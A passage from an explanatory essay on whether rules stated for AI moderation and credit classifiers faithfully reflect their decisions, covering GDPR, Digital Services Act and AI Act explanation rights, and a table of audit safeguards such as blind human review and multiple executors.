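Contesting a stand-in rule also achieves little. A user may persuade a platform to rewrite its harassment clause, only for the same classifier to remove their next post. When a rule is vague, such as a ban on exploiting vulnerable people, everyone may accept it and still disagree about what it covers.

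Knowing where a rule came from can also help people contest it. If users learn that the money-transfer rule came from labels by annotators who saw only reported messages, they can ask whether it works on ordinary ones. Otherwise, they have to find the weakness themselves after the rule takes effect.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin noted in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly clarified this in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The case concerned a customer in Austria who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

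According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company must explain its procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. If the material contains trade secrets, a court can examine it in private. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes the required explanation as covering the procedure and principles "actually applied". A stand-in rule would fail that test, but a copied rule could pass even if nobody had examined it, because the company could still describe it accurately.

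When a hosting service, such as a social media platform, removes or restricts a user's content for breaking its terms, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) usually requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, which term the content broke and why, and any use of automation to detect the content or make the decision.

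This should discourage stand-in rules, since the platform didn't rely on a clause that someone matched to the post afterwards. But the user can't easily tell when this has happened. The article doesn't require the platform to say where its rules came from or how another executor would have read them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the right applies even if a person makes the final decision. Annex III includes uses such as credit scoring and hiring but not ordinary content moderation, so Article 86 will seldom help someone whose message a safety classifier blocked.

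The guide says that Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect that July, postponed many obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) says that the Act's general application date did not change.

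Article 86 has therefore probably applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 6, which sets out which systems count as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

Other disclosure rules have similar gaps. Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on machine learning and statistical models in areas such as insurance, hiring and criminal justice. Every area had rules requiring some documentation, but none had rules requiring developers to commit to a procedure before they knew its results.

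### Which safeguards address which form

| Safeguard | Stand-in rule | Copied rule | Vague rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the rule itself produce the verdict | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Publish fidelity on the disagreement set | Can expose it | No effect | No effect |
| Record where the rule came from | Little effect | Shows what to check | Little effect |
| Have people judge cases without the classifier's verdict | No effect | Tests it directly | Shows how people read the term |
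| Apply the text with several executors | No effect | No effect | Can expose it |

A platform that lets the rule produce the verdict may miss harms that only the classifier catches. It could compromise by using the classifier to select posts and the rule to decide what happens to them. Every stated reason would then be true, but the selection could still be unfair. Suppose two groups each write 50 posts that break the rule, and the classifier selects 45 from one group and 20 from the other. The rule correctly removes all 65, but one group loses more than twice as many posts for the same behaviour. The platform should publish both the rule and how the classifier selects posts.

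A platform that keeps the classifier in charge should publish the rule's fidelity on the disagreement set, broken down by group, because overall fidelity was above 97% for all the misleading explanations that the law students saw. The group figures would still not reveal that a rule relies on a correlated feature, such as the forum in the dialect example. An auditor can test for this by writing the same post in both dialects. If the classifier's verdict changes and the rule's does not, the rule leaves out something the classifier uses. Someone outside the company should choose the test cases and repeat the test after each update.

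The record for a copied rule should list who labeled the original cases, which program proposed the rule and how many alternatives the team rejected. For a one-time analysis, such as evidence in a court case, Chou and colleagues recommend that developers register their search plan in advance. For models that change often, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that people can check a disputed decision against the model that made it. A record gives critics something specific to check, but it can't show that a rule is right, and it depends on the company's honesty.

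To test whether the judgment a rule copies from a classifier is sound, reviewers can judge cases without seeing the classifier's verdicts. They need a mixture of flagged and passed cases, because a set of only flagged cases would reveal the verdict. At least some reviewers should be people who didn't label the training data, since the classifier may have learned the original annotators' habits. In the money-transfer example, reviewers would read messages from both scammers and families, so the team would learn how often the rule is wrong before enforcing it.

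Having several models apply the same rule shows how much of the decision its wording leaves open. Clifford and colleagues did this with preference principles. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on similar data may share the same unexamined reading of a word like "vulnerable". Blind judgments from people can help reveal such a shared reading.

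The company should not choose the executors alone. Chou and colleagues tested a program that tries to settle disagreements between two models by checking them against real outcomes. When they picked the second model because it reversed a particular person's decision, both models ended up with the reversed decision for 6.5% to 41.9% of people, depending on the dataset. With a randomly chosen second model, the range was 1.1% to 19.9%. Part of the difference arises because a random model often agreed with the original decision from the start. Still, a company could pick a favourable second executor and present that executor's agreement as independent support.

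If independently chosen executors disagree about who counts as vulnerable, the policy team can define the term, add borderline examples and run the executors again. It can send cases still in dispute to a person, who gives a reason the user can appeal.
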